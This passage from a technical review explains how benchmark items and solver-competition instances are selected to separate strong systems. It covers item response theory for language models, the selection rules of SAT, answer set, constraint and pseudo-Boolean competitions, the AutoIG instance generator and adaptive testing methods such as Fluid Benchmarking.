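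The same reasoning applies to a reference panel of AI systems. As in the earlier example of eighteen systems, an item that half the panel passes may not separate the best two. To compare those two, the designer should look for items that each passes about half the time (or 68% of the time with four answer options), however few of the other systems pass them.

A benchmark can also remain useful for comparing other models when the best one scores close to the maximum. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested language models on writing logical proofs that a program can check. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. The same three models scored between 87.6% and 91.5% on MATH 500, an older set of mathematics problems, so the proof task separates them much more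 widely. Arkoudas and Batzoglou regard a benchmark as obsolete when most models score above 90%, but not when only the top two or three score around 95% or more. They also calculate Fisher information over chosen bands of ability, so that a task can be rated separately for weak and strong models.

The right difficulty can change even for a single system. In a simulated training run, Hofmann and colleagues found that the most informative HellaSwag items shifted from very easy ones to very hard ones as the model improved, a change that motivates adaptive testing.

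### Uncertain difficulties

So far the calculations have treated each item's difficulty as known, but researchers have to estimate it from the results of a reference panel, and panels of language models are small. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that an evaluation may have results from only tens or hundreds of distinct models, far fewer than the number of people who take a large human test. Testing the same model again reduces the noise in its results but doesn't add a model to the panel. If every model passes an item, researchers can tell that it is easy for those models but not how easy.

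*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) examines how this uncertainty affects estimates of information, using data from just twelve language models on 29,309 items from eleven benchmarks. Mandujano Reyes fitted an item response model with both a chance level and a ceiling, then counted the items whose information was below 0.0001, which is less than a 2,500th of the peak for an item with a = 1 and no guessing. With a single best estimate of each item's difficulty, 70% of the items fell below this threshold at the weakest language model's ability and 88% at the strongest model's. At the 25th percentile of ability, only 21% did.

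This roughly matches the theory, since most existing items are far too easy for the strongest model and many are too hard for the weakest. But an item that seems far from a model's ability may be closer than estimated, so Mandujano Reyes averaged each item's information over the range of difficulties consistent with the data. With this averaging, the share of nearly useless items fell to 9% for the weakest model and 6.5% for the strongest.

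The two calculations also rank the items differently. The correlation between their rankings was 0.28 at the 25th percentile of ability and −0.40 at the 75th, where items ranked high by one calculation tended to rank lower by the other. A designer who picks the most informative items for fairly strong models could therefore get a very different test depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty.

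Neither ranking is clearly right. Averaging gives an item that seems distant credit for the possibility that it isn't, so items with poorly known difficulty gain the most. It doesn't make an item that really is distant informative. The calculation also treats discrimination as exactly known, although information depends on its square, because letting both difficulty and discrimination vary made the model's predictions much less accurate.

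The uncertainty estimates may also be too large. Mandujano Reyes could confidently separate only 2 of the 66 pairs of models, which is surprising with so many items. If two models differ on a quarter of 29,309 items, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points is enough for significance in a paired test. The method's wide ranges for ability may come more from its approximations than from a lack of data. If its ranges for difficulty are also too wide, it will overrate distant items. The result is still a good reason not to trust a single estimate of information based on twelve models, but it is weaker evidence that the averaged version chooses better items.

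### When one ability isn't enough

Better estimates wouldn't help if the two-parameter model itself is wrong. It gives each system one ability, so as long as every item has a positive discrimination, a system with a higher ability is more likely to answer any given item correctly. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, using the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

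Two of the models, a version of Phi-3-mini and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, passed 3,253 and 3,239 items, but on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right. Two equally able systems will often differ by chance, so that number alone doesn't refute the single scale. The scores on individual tasks are stronger evidence against it. On questions about the order of adjectives, the Phi model scored 92% and the DeepSeek model 56%. On questions about geometric shapes, the Phi model scored 22% and the DeepSeek model 56%. Each task had 250 items, so both gaps are far too large to be chance. A single ability can't explain them, because it would put the same model ahead on both tasks.

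Some of these patterns have little to do with reasoning. In Web of Lies, a task with yes-or-no answers, BgGPT passed all 122 items whose correct answer was "Yes" and failed all 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. The records don't include the models' answers, but most likely BgGPT nearly always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma nearly always answered "No". All 250 items separate the two models, but they show only this difference in which answer each model favours. If a designer had chosen mostly items with the answer "Yes", BgGPT would have appeared far stronger than Hebrew-Gemma.

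Luo and colleagues describe such patterns by placing models and items on a two-dimensional map. A model's chance of passing still depends on its overall ability and the item's difficulty, but it also falls as the distance between the model and the item on the map grows. In a separate analysis of 100 models, the map improved predictions of held-out results in all ten trials. It did so even after the researchers allowed for how each model performed on each task and with each correct answer, so the models differ in more than their preference for certain answers.

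The researchers then removed the estimated effect of answer preferences from the scores. The Phi model fell from 396th place to 814th, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. Half of the models moved at least 61 places. The new ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. In another experiment, with 17 models, the researchers compared rankings based on the letters of the answer options with a ranking based on their text. Adjusting for letter preferences lowered the correlation between the rankings from 0.98 to 0.88.

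More complicated models don't always work better. Hofmann and colleagues got better results with one ability for each benchmark than with models that had several abilities, or with one ability across all six benchmarks. Their results suggest that a single scale may be adequate for a narrow set of items but misleading for a broad one.

A system's estimated ability can also depend on how the evaluator collects its answers. Takayama and Shimizu combined results from two public leaderboards on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. One set recorded the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, and the other whether its answer was right. The estimated abilities differed systematically between the two, so a target difficulty estimated with one procedure may be wrong for a benchmark that uses another.

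## How do solver competitions choose and generate their instances?

Organisers of solver competitions usually run a few established solvers on a large collection of instances, use the running times to judge how hard each instance is, and select a few hundred for the competition. They rarely fit item response models. Most of the examples below involve SAT solvers, constraint solvers and the answer set solvers described earlier. A SAT solver determines whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. A constraint solver finds values for variables that satisfy a list of conditions. For example, it might assign times to classes so that no teacher has two classes at once.

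Without careful selection, most of a competition's instances may be useless for comparing strong solvers. Hoos and colleagues looked at how clasp, a leading answer set solver, performed on the instances from three successive competitions. Clasp needed more than nine seconds but still finished within the cutoff on only about 10% of them. It either solved the rest within nine seconds or failed to solve them before the cutoff.

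### Sorting instances by hardness

For the SAT Challenge 2012, the organisers ran five of the best solvers from the previous SAT Competition on every available instance. The cutoff was 15 minutes, and the organisers sorted the instances into four classes:

- Easy: all five solvers finish within 90 seconds.
- Medium: all five finish within 15 minutes, but at least one needs more than 90 seconds.
- Hard: at least one finishes within 45 minutes, but not all five finish within 15.
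- Too hard: none finishes within 45 minutes.

They aimed for a set with equal numbers of medium and hard instances and none from the other two classes. Because the 45-minute limit is three times the cutoff, the hard class can include instances that no older solver finishes in time but an improved one might. All five reference solvers solve the medium instances, so the number solved doesn't separate those five. The medium instances are included to rank weaker entrants and to show whether a new solver performs worse than its predecessors.

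Other organisers have used different rules. The table below includes those of the 2009 SAT Competition and those for constraint solvers in XCSP Competition's *XCSP 2019 Solvers Competition* (2019). *The Seventh Answer Set Programming Competition* (Gebser, Maratea and Ricca, 2019) describes the rules for answer set solvers. CASC's *The CADE ATP System Competition* gives the 2026 rules for theorem provers, which search for logical proofs. Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *Benchmarks selection* (2024) and its 2025 and 2026 successors explain the rules for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle constraints on weighted sums of 0/1 variables, such as 3x + 2y ≥ 4.

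| Competition | Reference panel | Easy instances | Medium and hard instances | Instances that the panel can't solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition 2009 | Three solvers from 2007 | 10% | 40% medium, 50% hard | Allowed within the hard half |
| SAT Challenge 2012 | Five leading solvers | None | 50% medium, 50% hard | None |
| XCSP 2019 | Top three solvers from 2018 | 10% | 35% medium, 35% hard | 20% |
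| Seventh ASP Competition | Three solvers | 20%, but none that all three finish within 20 seconds | 20% medium, 20% hard | 20% (the last 20% can come from any class) |
| QBF Gallery 2023 | Various recent solvers | None that all solve in under a second | No quota | No quota |
| CASC 2026 | Many provers, including some not competing | Only if other problems run short | Random choice | Only if other problems run short |
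| Pseudo-Boolean 2024 and 2025 | None | No limit | Random choice | No limit |
| Pseudo-Boolean 2026 | Four or five solvers | At most 20% in the main tracks | Random choice | No limit |

Organisers can't always meet their target percentages. The answer set organisers wanted 20 instances from each kind of problem, with at least four from each hardness class. They had only three easy instances of Graceful Graphs, so they took a fifth medium one instead. For three other kinds, no reference solver could finish any instance within 40 minutes, twice the competition's cutoff, but the organisers still selected 20 of each. XCSP's organisers had to change the proportions in one of their smaller tracks to 30% easy, 30% medium, 10% hard and 30% unsolved.

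Names such as "medium" also mean different things in different competitions. XCSP's organisers averaged the running times of their three reference solvers and counted a failure as 80 minutes, twice the time limit. If two solvers finish instantly and the third fails, the average is about 27 minutes, which falls in XCSP's medium class of 2 to 30 minutes. Under the SAT Challenge's rules, the same instance would be hard because one solver failed. Of the two medium classes, only XCSP's can therefore include instances that separate the reference solvers.

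The rules differ most on instances that the reference solvers can't solve. In 2009, the SAT organisers selected 292 instances from practical applications after removing duplicates, and 97 of these had no known answer. If no entrant solved them either, a third of the set did not separate the solvers. XCSP's organisers expected their unsolved instances to remain unsolved but included them as a challenge. Such instances can be more useful in optimisation, where a solver may find a good solution without proving it is the best. One of the two scoring methods in the answer set competition compares the quality of these solutions, so an instance can still separate solvers when none of them completes it.

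CASC rates each problem from 0 (easy) to 1 (unsolved), based on the past results of many provers. Its organisers select problems rated from 0.21 to 0.99 before any others. They reason that most entrants would solve easier problems and probably none would solve those rated 1. The range includes problems that hardly any prover can solve, which suits a competition that awards trophies to winners.

Teams can send their provers to CASC early so that the results count towards the problem ratings. If one of these provers solves a previously unsolved problem, that problem's rating falls below 1 and it becomes eligible. But the ratings also depend on provers that don't enter the competition, so the selection may include problems that all or none of the entrants solve. CASC's organisers accept this, noting that such problems help show how the entrants compare with the state of the art but leave fewer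 problems that differentiate the entrants.

These problems don't affect CASC's ranking because it counts solved problems and uses running times only to break ties. SMT-COMP (2026), a competition for solvers that combine logic with theories such as arithmetic, also ranks by the number of problems solved, with some weighting.

Measuring hardness takes a lot of computing time. XCSP's organisers needed 698 days of processor time to run three solvers on 24,451 instances, or about 14 minutes per run. They would have preferred to judge each instance by the fastest of all the solvers, but running them all would have taken too much computing time. The answer set organisers kept the same three reference solvers as in the previous competition, partly so that they could reuse results that had taken about 212 days of processor time.

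### Fairness between contestants

Contestants often submit instances as well as solvers, so organisers have to prevent any one contributor from having too much influence. In the 2026 pseudo-Boolean competition, one contestant submitted 2,289 of the 2,503 new instances. Another, Daiki Tanaka, submitted 156 instances of a problem called market split and entered a solver that handles only that problem. The solver attempted nine of the 585 instances in its track, solved five and came last (Pseudo-Boolean Competition, 2026). The organisers normally choose only ten instances from each domain, their term for a group of similar instances. If they had included all 156 of Tanaka's, market split would have made up about a fifth of the track.

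The pseudo-Boolean rules also limit each submitter to 5% of the selected set, and the 2009 SAT rules limited each source to 10%. CASC instead limits the number of very similar problems, using lists of them that come with its problem library. If a category has 100 problems and four of these lists each contain at least 20 eligible ones, the organisers take at most 20 from each. Hoos and colleagues prefer to measure similarity directly, because two instances from different sources can resemble each other more than two from the same source.

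Even exact duplicates are easy to miss. The 2009 SAT organisers selected 300 application instances and then had to remove eight duplicates, some of which they had classified as both medium and hard. Their second set, of specially constructed puzzles and mathematical problems, fell from 300 to 281. The pseudo-Boolean organisers check for duplicates by comparing the files' digital fingerprints, but they acknowledge that this misses copies with renamed variables or reordered constraints.

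CASC's organisers make such changes deliberately. They remove comments and shuffle the parts of each problem, so that no prover gains or loses from how it was written. They also release the latest version of their problem library only after the competition has started. When selecting problems, they choose new ones first until these make up half of each category or run out. This makes it harder for developers to win by tuning their systems to known problems.

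According to SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, each team in the main track must submit 20 new instances. At least ten must take MiniSat, a well-known older solver, more than a minute, and the team's own solver must be able to solve those within an hour. The rule discourages trivial or impossible instances. It also encourages teams to submit instances that their own solvers handle well, though every team has the same opportunity to do so.

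Even when instances are chosen at random, contestants need to know that the organisers didn't repeat the draw until they liked the result. The organisers of the answer set programming competition started their random number generator with the winning numbers from the EuroMillions lottery of 2 May 2017. XCSP's organisers sent contestants a digital fingerprint of the selection program and its data before the competition. Contestants couldn't work out the selection from the fingerprint, but they could use it afterwards to check that neither the program nor its data had been changed.

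### Random selection in the pseudo-Boolean competition

In 2024 and 2025, the pseudo-Boolean competition's organisers selected instances at random from each domain, without measuring their hardness. They took 15 per domain in the main track for problems that only require a solution, and 10 in the other tracks. If a domain had too few, they took them all. They admitted that the method was imperfect but described it as "automated, mainly random and largely independent of the submitted solvers".

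The strongest reason for random selection is that it doesn't depend on solvers' past results. When organisers instead choose instances that were hard for last year's winners, those solvers' weaknesses help to determine this year's set. Random selection also doesn't require hundreds of days of processor time, and anyone can repeat it with the published program and random seed. It can still go wrong, as in 2025, when an extra blank line in a file ended the selection early and left out 105 instances. The organisers noticed in time to restore them.

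The disadvantage of random selection is that it can produce many easy instances. Solvers finished many of the 2025 instances very quickly, so the steering committee decided to limit the share of easy ones in 2026. Members considered limits between 10% and 20% and chose 20%, though not unanimously.

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition organisers counted an instance as easy if every solver in a chosen panel finished it within 60 seconds. For each of the two main tracks, they started the panel with the solver that had solved the most instances in 2025. They then added the solver that had solved the most of those the first had missed, and chose a third in the same way. In the track for finding any solution, the first solver had solved 406 instances, the second added 34 and the third added nine, so these three approximated what all the entrants could solve together. The organisers also included the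 two lowest-ranked general-purpose solvers so that the definition wouldn't depend only on the best ones.

By this definition, 35.5% of the 20,906 available instances in the track for finding any solution were easy, so the organisers aimed for three easy and twelve harder ones from each domain. In the track for finding the best solution, only 15.4% of the 15,268 instances were easy, already below the limit, so they kept the purely random selection. They didn't check whether the newly submitted instances were easy.

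The new rule limits easy instances but not unsolved ones. In the 2026 optimisation track, every solver failed to complete the same 141 of the 585 instances. The ranking added up each solver's running times and counted every failure as two hours, so these instances added 1,015,200 seconds to every score. This was 63% of the winner's total of 1,607,474 seconds, but it did not affect the winner's lead of 150,616 seconds over the next solver. In the track for finding any solution, only 28 of the 492 instances remained unsolved.

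### Selecting a smaller set automatically

Competition organisers mainly want to rank solvers, but developers also need test sets for improving them. Hoos and colleagues designed a selection procedure for this purpose, starting from a large collection and a panel of strong solvers. Its steps are:

1. Remove every instance that no reference solver solves within the cutoff.
2. Remove every instance that all the reference solvers solve within 10% of the cutoff.
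3. Group the remaining instances into clusters according to measurable features, such as the number of variables or the number of rules of each type.
4. Draw a target hardness at random from a chosen probability distribution, and take the remaining instance whose average running time across the panel is closest to it.
5. Add that instance to the set unless its cluster is already at its limit, and return to step 4 until the set is full.

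(The first step follows the pseudocode of Hoos and colleagues. Their prose could mean that every solver must solve an instance for it to remain, which would be a much stricter filter.)

The procedure was applied to three collections, one of answer set instances and two of SAT instances. The panel for the answer set collection was clasp, cmodels and smodels. For both SAT collections, the panel was five leading solvers from the SAT Challenge 2012. The cutoff was 15 minutes.

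| | SAT, applications | SAT, crafted | Answer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances collected | 649 | 850 | 2,589 |
| Left after removing unsolved instances | 404 | 506 | 2,190 |
| Left after removing easy instances | 393 | 425 | 1,431 |
| Clusters | 13 | 13 | 25 |
| Largest share allowed for one cluster | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Instances to select | 200 | 200 | 300 |

A few instances also dropped out because calculating their features took too long.

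The fourth step sets the mix of difficulties in the final set. The researchers tried a normal distribution, which favours middling average times, as well as log-normal and exponential distributions, which have a long tail of very hard instances. An instance can have a middling average even if no solver finds it moderately hard. If half the reference solvers finish instantly and the other half reach the cutoff, the average is half the cutoff. A distribution centred on such times can therefore favour instances that separate these solvers, even though the procedure doesn't measure discrimination directly.

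Hoos and colleagues tested the selected sets by using them to tune clasp, which has about 50 settings that affect its performance. An automatic tuning program searched for the best settings twice, once on the full collection and once on the selected set. The researchers then ran both tuned versions on both sets, counting a failure as ten times the cutoff.

They summarised the results in what they call a Q*-score. For each of the two sets, they divided the average time of the version tuned on the full collection by that of the version tuned on the selected set. The score is the product of the two ratios, and a score above 1 favours tuning on the selected set.

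| Distribution of target hardness | SAT, applications | SAT, crafted | Answer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| Log-normal | 0.66 | 1.04 | 1.90 |
| Exponential | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.20 |

The log-normal distribution had both the best and the worst result. On the SAT application instances, where it scored 0.66, the version of clasp tuned on the selected set was slower on both the selected set and the full collection. The normal distribution scored well above 1 on all three collections, so Hoos and colleagues recommend it. (The published running times give 1.00 instead of 1.04 for the log-normal distribution on the crafted instances, so the 1.04 is probably a misprint.)

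The score can be above 1 even when performance on the full collection is worse. The exponential distribution scored 1.20 on the answer set instances because tuning on the selected set made clasp much faster on that set. On the full collection, the average time was 7% worse than with the settings tuned on the full collection. Four of the nine selected sets led to worse results on the full collection. With the normal distribution, average times on the full collections improved by 4%, 1% and 13%. These gains are smaller than the scores suggest, and each comes from a single selected set, so chance may explain part of the difference between distributions.

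Even equal performance would be useful, because computing time for clasp on the answer set instances fell from 215 hours to 25. Hoos and colleagues think the tuned settings improved because the selected sets covered the clusters more evenly, so the tuning program couldn't do well by concentrating on the most common type of instance. But tuning on the selected set sometimes slowed clasp on the easy instances that the procedure had discarded.

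### Tuning difficulty with one parameter

Designers who select instances from a collection are limited to what it contains, but those who generate their own can sometimes control the difficulty directly. The best-known example is random 3-SAT, in which each formula consists of many clauses. Each clause lists three randomly chosen variables with a randomly chosen value for each, and requires at least one of the variables to have its listed value.

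The main parameter is the number of clauses per variable. With few clauses, nearly every formula has many solutions and a solver finds one quickly. With many, nearly every formula is contradictory, and a solver that searches systematically soon runs into contradictions whatever it tries. At about 4.26 clauses per variable, for large formulas, the chance that a formula has a solution drops sharply from almost 1 to almost 0. Experiments in the early 1990s with the Davis–Putnam procedure, an ancestor of many modern SAT solvers, found that running times peaked near this point.

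For the 2009 SAT Competition, the organisers tested complete solvers, which can prove that a formula has no solution, on generated formulas with 360 to 560 variables and 4.26 clauses per variable. For incomplete solvers, which can only find solutions, they generated formulas with 2,000 to 18,000 variables and 4.2 clauses per variable, a ratio at which most formulas still have a solution. The incomplete solvers solved nearly all of these in the first stage, so the organisers added formulas with up to 26,000 variables for the second. The ratio alone doesn't make an instance hard, and the right size depends on the solvers being tested.

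The answer set organisers similarly set the parameters for one of their random problem types close to the sharp change from solvable to unsolvable, while keeping the expected average solving time under the 20-minute cutoff. Of the 123 available instances, 121 were classed as hard, meaning that at least one reference solver finished within 40 minutes and at least one failed to finish within 20. The other two were classed as too hard.

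Heisinger and colleagues made formulas of increasing size for part of the QBF Gallery. Each family had 71 formulas, with a size parameter from 5 to 75, and a solver received the next formula only after finishing the previous one. This let the organisers measure how far each solver got without choosing a single difficulty in advance or running solvers on many formulas they could not solve.

### Searching for instances that separate solvers

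Most practical problems have many parameters, and nobody knows in advance which combinations will separate the solvers, so researchers can let a program search for suitable instances. Gent and colleagues did this in 2014 to choose among formulations of the same constraint problem. They ran the formulations on each generated instance and considered one beaten if another was faster by a chosen factor. Any formulation that finished within a second was exempt, so that trivial instances wouldn't count as separating anything. An instance's quality was the share of formulations beaten on it.

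This measure is highest when one formulation beats all the others, even if the instance doesn't separate the others. It therefore suits finding the best formulation better than ranking them all. The knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to pack within a weight limit, had 64 formulations. The search found different winners for instances with a solution and instances without one. With only one kind of instance, the researchers would have missed one of these winners.

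The searches didn't always work. Gent and colleagues compared random sampling with two guided methods, one based on SMAC, a program for tuning algorithms. On a problem about scheduling groups of golfers, most possible instances were far too hard, and in two of three attempts the SMAC-based method found no instance that separated the formulations.

Later work distinguishes two kinds of generated instance, graded and discriminating. *Instance generation via generator instances* (Akgün, Dang and colleagues, 2019) defines a graded instance as one that is neither too easy nor too hard for a particular solver. A discriminating instance is easy for one solver and hard for another.

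*Discriminating instance generation from abstract specifications* (Akgün, Dang and colleagues, 2020) applied the second idea to constraint solvers and mixed integer programming solvers. Constraint solvers repeatedly rule out values that a variable can't take. Mixed integer programming solvers usually begin with an easier version of the problem in which whole-number variables may take fractional values. The two kinds often need different input formats, so the researchers started from an abstract description of the problem that didn't favour either.

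*A Framework for Generating Informative Benchmark Instances* (Dang, Akgün and colleagues, 2022) combines graded and discriminating instances in a system called AutoIG. A researcher first writes a description of valid instances with adjustable parameters. For a scheduling problem, these include the number of tasks and the average number of other tasks that must directly follow each one. A tuning program called irace chooses the parameter values, and a constraint solver constructs an instance that fits them. AutoIG then runs the solver being tested and returns a penalty to irace, which drops parameter values that do badly and tries new ones similar to those that do well.

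In the search for graded instances, the penalty is −1 if the solver needs between 10 seconds and 20 minutes to solve the instance, and 0 if the instance is easier or harder. Lower penalties are better. Parameter values that can't produce a valid instance get an extremely large penalty, so irace drops them immediately.

A search for discriminating instances needs a favoured solver, which must finish within 20 minutes, and a base solver, which must take at least 10 seconds. AutoIG scores both with the rules of the MiniZinc Challenge, the main competition for constraint solvers. If one solver finds a better solution, it gets 1 point and the other gets 0. If their solutions are equally good, they split the point according to their running times. For example, if the favoured solver takes 20 seconds and the base solver takes 180, they get 0.9 and 0.1. The penalty is the negative of the favoured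 solver's score divided by the base solver's, here −9, so irace searches for instances where the favoured solver's advantage is as large as possible.

### What AutoIG found

Dang and colleagues tested AutoIG on five problems from the MiniZinc Challenge: coordinating construction robots, cutting carpets, planning a route that collects the most reward, scheduling tasks with limited resources, and planning production. They used four solvers. OR-Tools had won the challenge several years in a row, and Picat-SAT had often come second. Chuffed is a constraint solver that the organisers used in scoring, and Yuck is a local search solver, which repeatedly makes small changes to a candidate solution.

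Each search for graded instances was limited to 2,000 evaluations. Most searches found hundreds, but for OR-Tools they found only four on carpet cutting and one on route planning. On carpet cutting, the parameters often produced no valid instance, and most of the valid ones had no solution, which OR-Tools proved almost immediately. On route planning, OR-Tools solved most instances too quickly. Yuck also had few graded instances on two problems, but there most of the generated instances were too hard for it. The number of graded instances is therefore of little use for judging a solver unless the researchers also record why the others failed to qualify.

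The researchers then took up to 50 graded instances per solver for each problem and ran all four solvers on the combined set. The competition had used only five to ten instances per problem. On three problems, the ranking stayed almost the same. On resource scheduling, OR-Tools and Chuffed swapped places, as did Picat-SAT and Yuck. On production planning, Picat-SAT no longer ranked above Chuffed.

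The combined set treats the solvers evenly, since each contributes up to 50 instances that it can solve in a reasonable time. But this also helps weak solvers such as Yuck, which had scored zero on several problems in the competition. Part of Yuck's improvement must come from added instances that the researchers selected because it could solve them. The new ranking uses far more instances, but they don't represent what users typically need to solve.

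AutoIG searched for instances on which OR-Tools did better than Yuck or Picat-SAT, and for instances on which it did worse. On the competition's own instances, OR-Tools had beaten Yuck every time on all five problems. AutoIG found instances on which Yuck did better in three of them: 431 in construction, 110 in resource scheduling and three in production planning. It found none in carpet cutting or route planning. Yuck can therefore beat OR-Tools on some instances, but these counts don't establish that it often does, because AutoIG was searching for such cases.

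The failure to find instances that favour Yuck in carpet cutting or route planning is also weaker evidence than it seems. An instance can favour Yuck only if it takes OR-Tools at least 10 seconds, and the search for graded instances had produced almost none that did so in either problem. Yuck may be worse on both, as Dang and colleagues conclude, but a generator that produced harder instances would be a fairer test.

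For a developer, the size of a solver's advantage can matter more than the number of wins. In resource scheduling, AutoIG found more instances where Picat-SAT beat OR-Tools than where Yuck did, but Yuck's advantage was usually much larger. Dang and colleagues conclude that Yuck would complement OR-Tools better in a portfolio, a collection of solvers that can compensate for one another's weaknesses. Picat-SAT might add little, although it ranked well above Yuck on the graded instances.

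The generated instances also exposed errors in the solver Yuck, which reported values for solutions that broke the problem's rules on 41 of 183 construction instances and 90 of 154 carpet cutting instances. All of these instances had been generated for other solvers.

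## How are separating items chosen for language models?

Organisers of solver competitions usually have to run a reference panel before they can judge an instance. Designers of language model tests can often skip this step, because public leaderboards already record how hundreds of models did on each question. Researchers use these records to shorten existing benchmarks in three ways. Adaptive tests choose each model's next question based on its answers so far. The other two methods give every model the same short set of questions, either those on which past models' answers disagreed most or those with the most Fisher information.

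### How an adaptive test proceeds

An adaptive test needs estimates of every item's difficulty and discrimination before it starts. For their version, Fluid Benchmarking, Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate two-parameter model to each of six benchmarks. They used the results of 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of how openly available models scored. They left out fine-tuned and merged models, because clusters of near-copies could distort the estimates. The test then repeats three steps:

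1. Give the model the unused item with the most information at its current estimated ability.
2. Record whether it passes.
3. Re-estimate its ability from all its results so far, and return to step 1 until the test reaches its planned length.

The example below is invented. Every item has a discrimination of 1, and the bank contains an item at any difficulty the test needs.

| Item | Difficulty | Result | New ability estimate | Standard error |
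|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Pass | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | Pass | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.74 | Fail | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The calculation assumes that abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without this kind of assumption, a model that passed the first item would get an infinite ability estimate, because a higher ability always makes a pass more likely. Each later item adds about 0.25 units of information, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 40 items. If the discrimination were 2, about ten would be enough.

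Another adaptive test, in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), asks medical questions and starts each model on a random item. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to scores between pass and fail. ATLAS, which Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, accounts for guessing and picks at random from the five most informative items so that it doesn't rely too heavily on one type.

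### What Fluid Benchmarking achieved

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six language models with 2.8 billion to 65 billion parameters. They used 61 to 94 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of each model, 467 in total. With six benchmarks, that made 2,802 pairs of checkpoint and benchmark. They excluded models related to these six from the panel.

One study compared three methods. The first gives the language model random items and reports the share it passes. The second also gives random items but estimates ability with an item response model. The third estimates ability the same way but chooses items adaptively. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the ability scale, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of adaptive selection.

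| | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rank distance** | | | | |
| Random items, share passed | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| **Variation during training** | | | | |
| Random items, share passed | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
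| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Rank distance is the gap between a model's ranks on two benchmarks that test a similar skill, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which both test common sense. Variation is the total size of the rises and falls in a model's results during training, divided by the net change from the first checkpoint to the last. A steady climb gives a variation of about 1. Lower values are better for both measures.

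Hofmann and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in rank distance to the ability scale and most of the reduction in variation to adaptive choice. The figures at 100 items support this, with the ability scale accounting for 6.3 places of the 8.2-place improvement in rank distance and adaptive choice for 11.7 points of the 13.7-point fall in variation. At ten items the division is less clear, because the ability scale accounts for more than half of the improvement on both measures.

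Fluid Benchmarking's advantage in rank distance over random items scored in the ordinary way shrinks from 9.9 places with ten items to 0.8 with 500. At 500 items, its main benefit is a smoother training curve.

Adaptive testing also still detected progress after ordinary scores levelled off. In the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while its ability as estimated by adaptive testing kept rising.

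The exact size of the fall in variation is less certain. Accuracy on the full benchmarks had a variation of 23.8, more than twice that of 500 random items, although a larger test should fluctuate less. This is probably because the measure divides by the net change. If a model ends training with nearly the score it started with, even small fluctuations produce a huge ratio, and a few such cases can dominate the average.

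### The dispute over variance

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) wrote of the "false promise" of item response theory for language models. They tested tinyBenchmarks, a method that groups items with similar fitted parameters and keeps 100 representatives. When they trained the same model several times from different random starting points, the variation in its HellaSwag scores between runs rose from 0.21 with the full benchmark to 2.06 with the 100 items. Using the smaller set also reversed up to 12% of pairwise comparisons among 70 models.

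Much of that increase must come from using fewer items. By the square-root rule, scores on a random 100 of HellaSwag's 10,042 items would also vary about ten times as much as scores on the full set. A fair test of item response theory has to compare item sets of the same size.

Hofmann and colleagues found that scores on 100 items chosen by tinyBenchmarks varied more during training than scores on 100 random items, with a variation of 30.5 against 19.8. They argue that the problem is giving every model the same items, since choosing items adaptively for each model reduced the variation to 6.1.

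When Hofmann and colleagues used 100 random items, switching from accuracy to ability increased variation on three of the six benchmarks, including a rise from 3.8 to 12.0 on HellaSwag. The overall average fell only because of a large drop on MMLU. The ability scale alone can therefore make results noisier, but choosing items adaptively brought variation below that of ordinary random testing on all six benchmarks. These results only partly answer Madaan and colleagues, who were mainly concerned with differences between training runs, because Hofmann and colleagues measured fluctuations within a run.

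### When to stop, and how to report the result

An adaptive test can stop when its estimate is precise enough instead of after a fixed number of items. In one demonstration, Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test when the standard error fell below the average gap in ability between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. On HellaSwag, a model needed about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

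That standard is too loose for ranking neighbouring models. When two models each have a standard error that large, their difference must be about 2.8 times the average gap to be significant at the 5% level, so the rule can separate models about three places apart. Separating neighbours would take nearly eight times as much information.

The standard error can also be too small, because it is calculated as if the item response model were correct. ATLAS stops when its standard error reaches a chosen level, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. At the strictest level, 0.1, the average error should be about 0.08. Li and colleagues compared the results with abilities estimated from the whole item bank and found an average error of 0.064 on TruthfulQA, but 0.155 on WinoGrande and 0.157 on HellaSwag, about twice the expected error.

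Evaluators also can't compare models by the share of items they pass on an adaptive test. Strong models get harder items, so a strong model and a weak one may both pass about half. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of repeated tests on an AI agent as it changed, therefore estimates the pass rate on the full benchmark. The method counts the items the model passed, adds its predicted chance of passing each item it wasn't given, and divides by the total number of items. Suppose a model passes 10 of the 20 items it is given, and its estimated ability implies an average chance of 80% on the other 980. Its estimated score is (10 + 784) / 1,000, or 79.4%.

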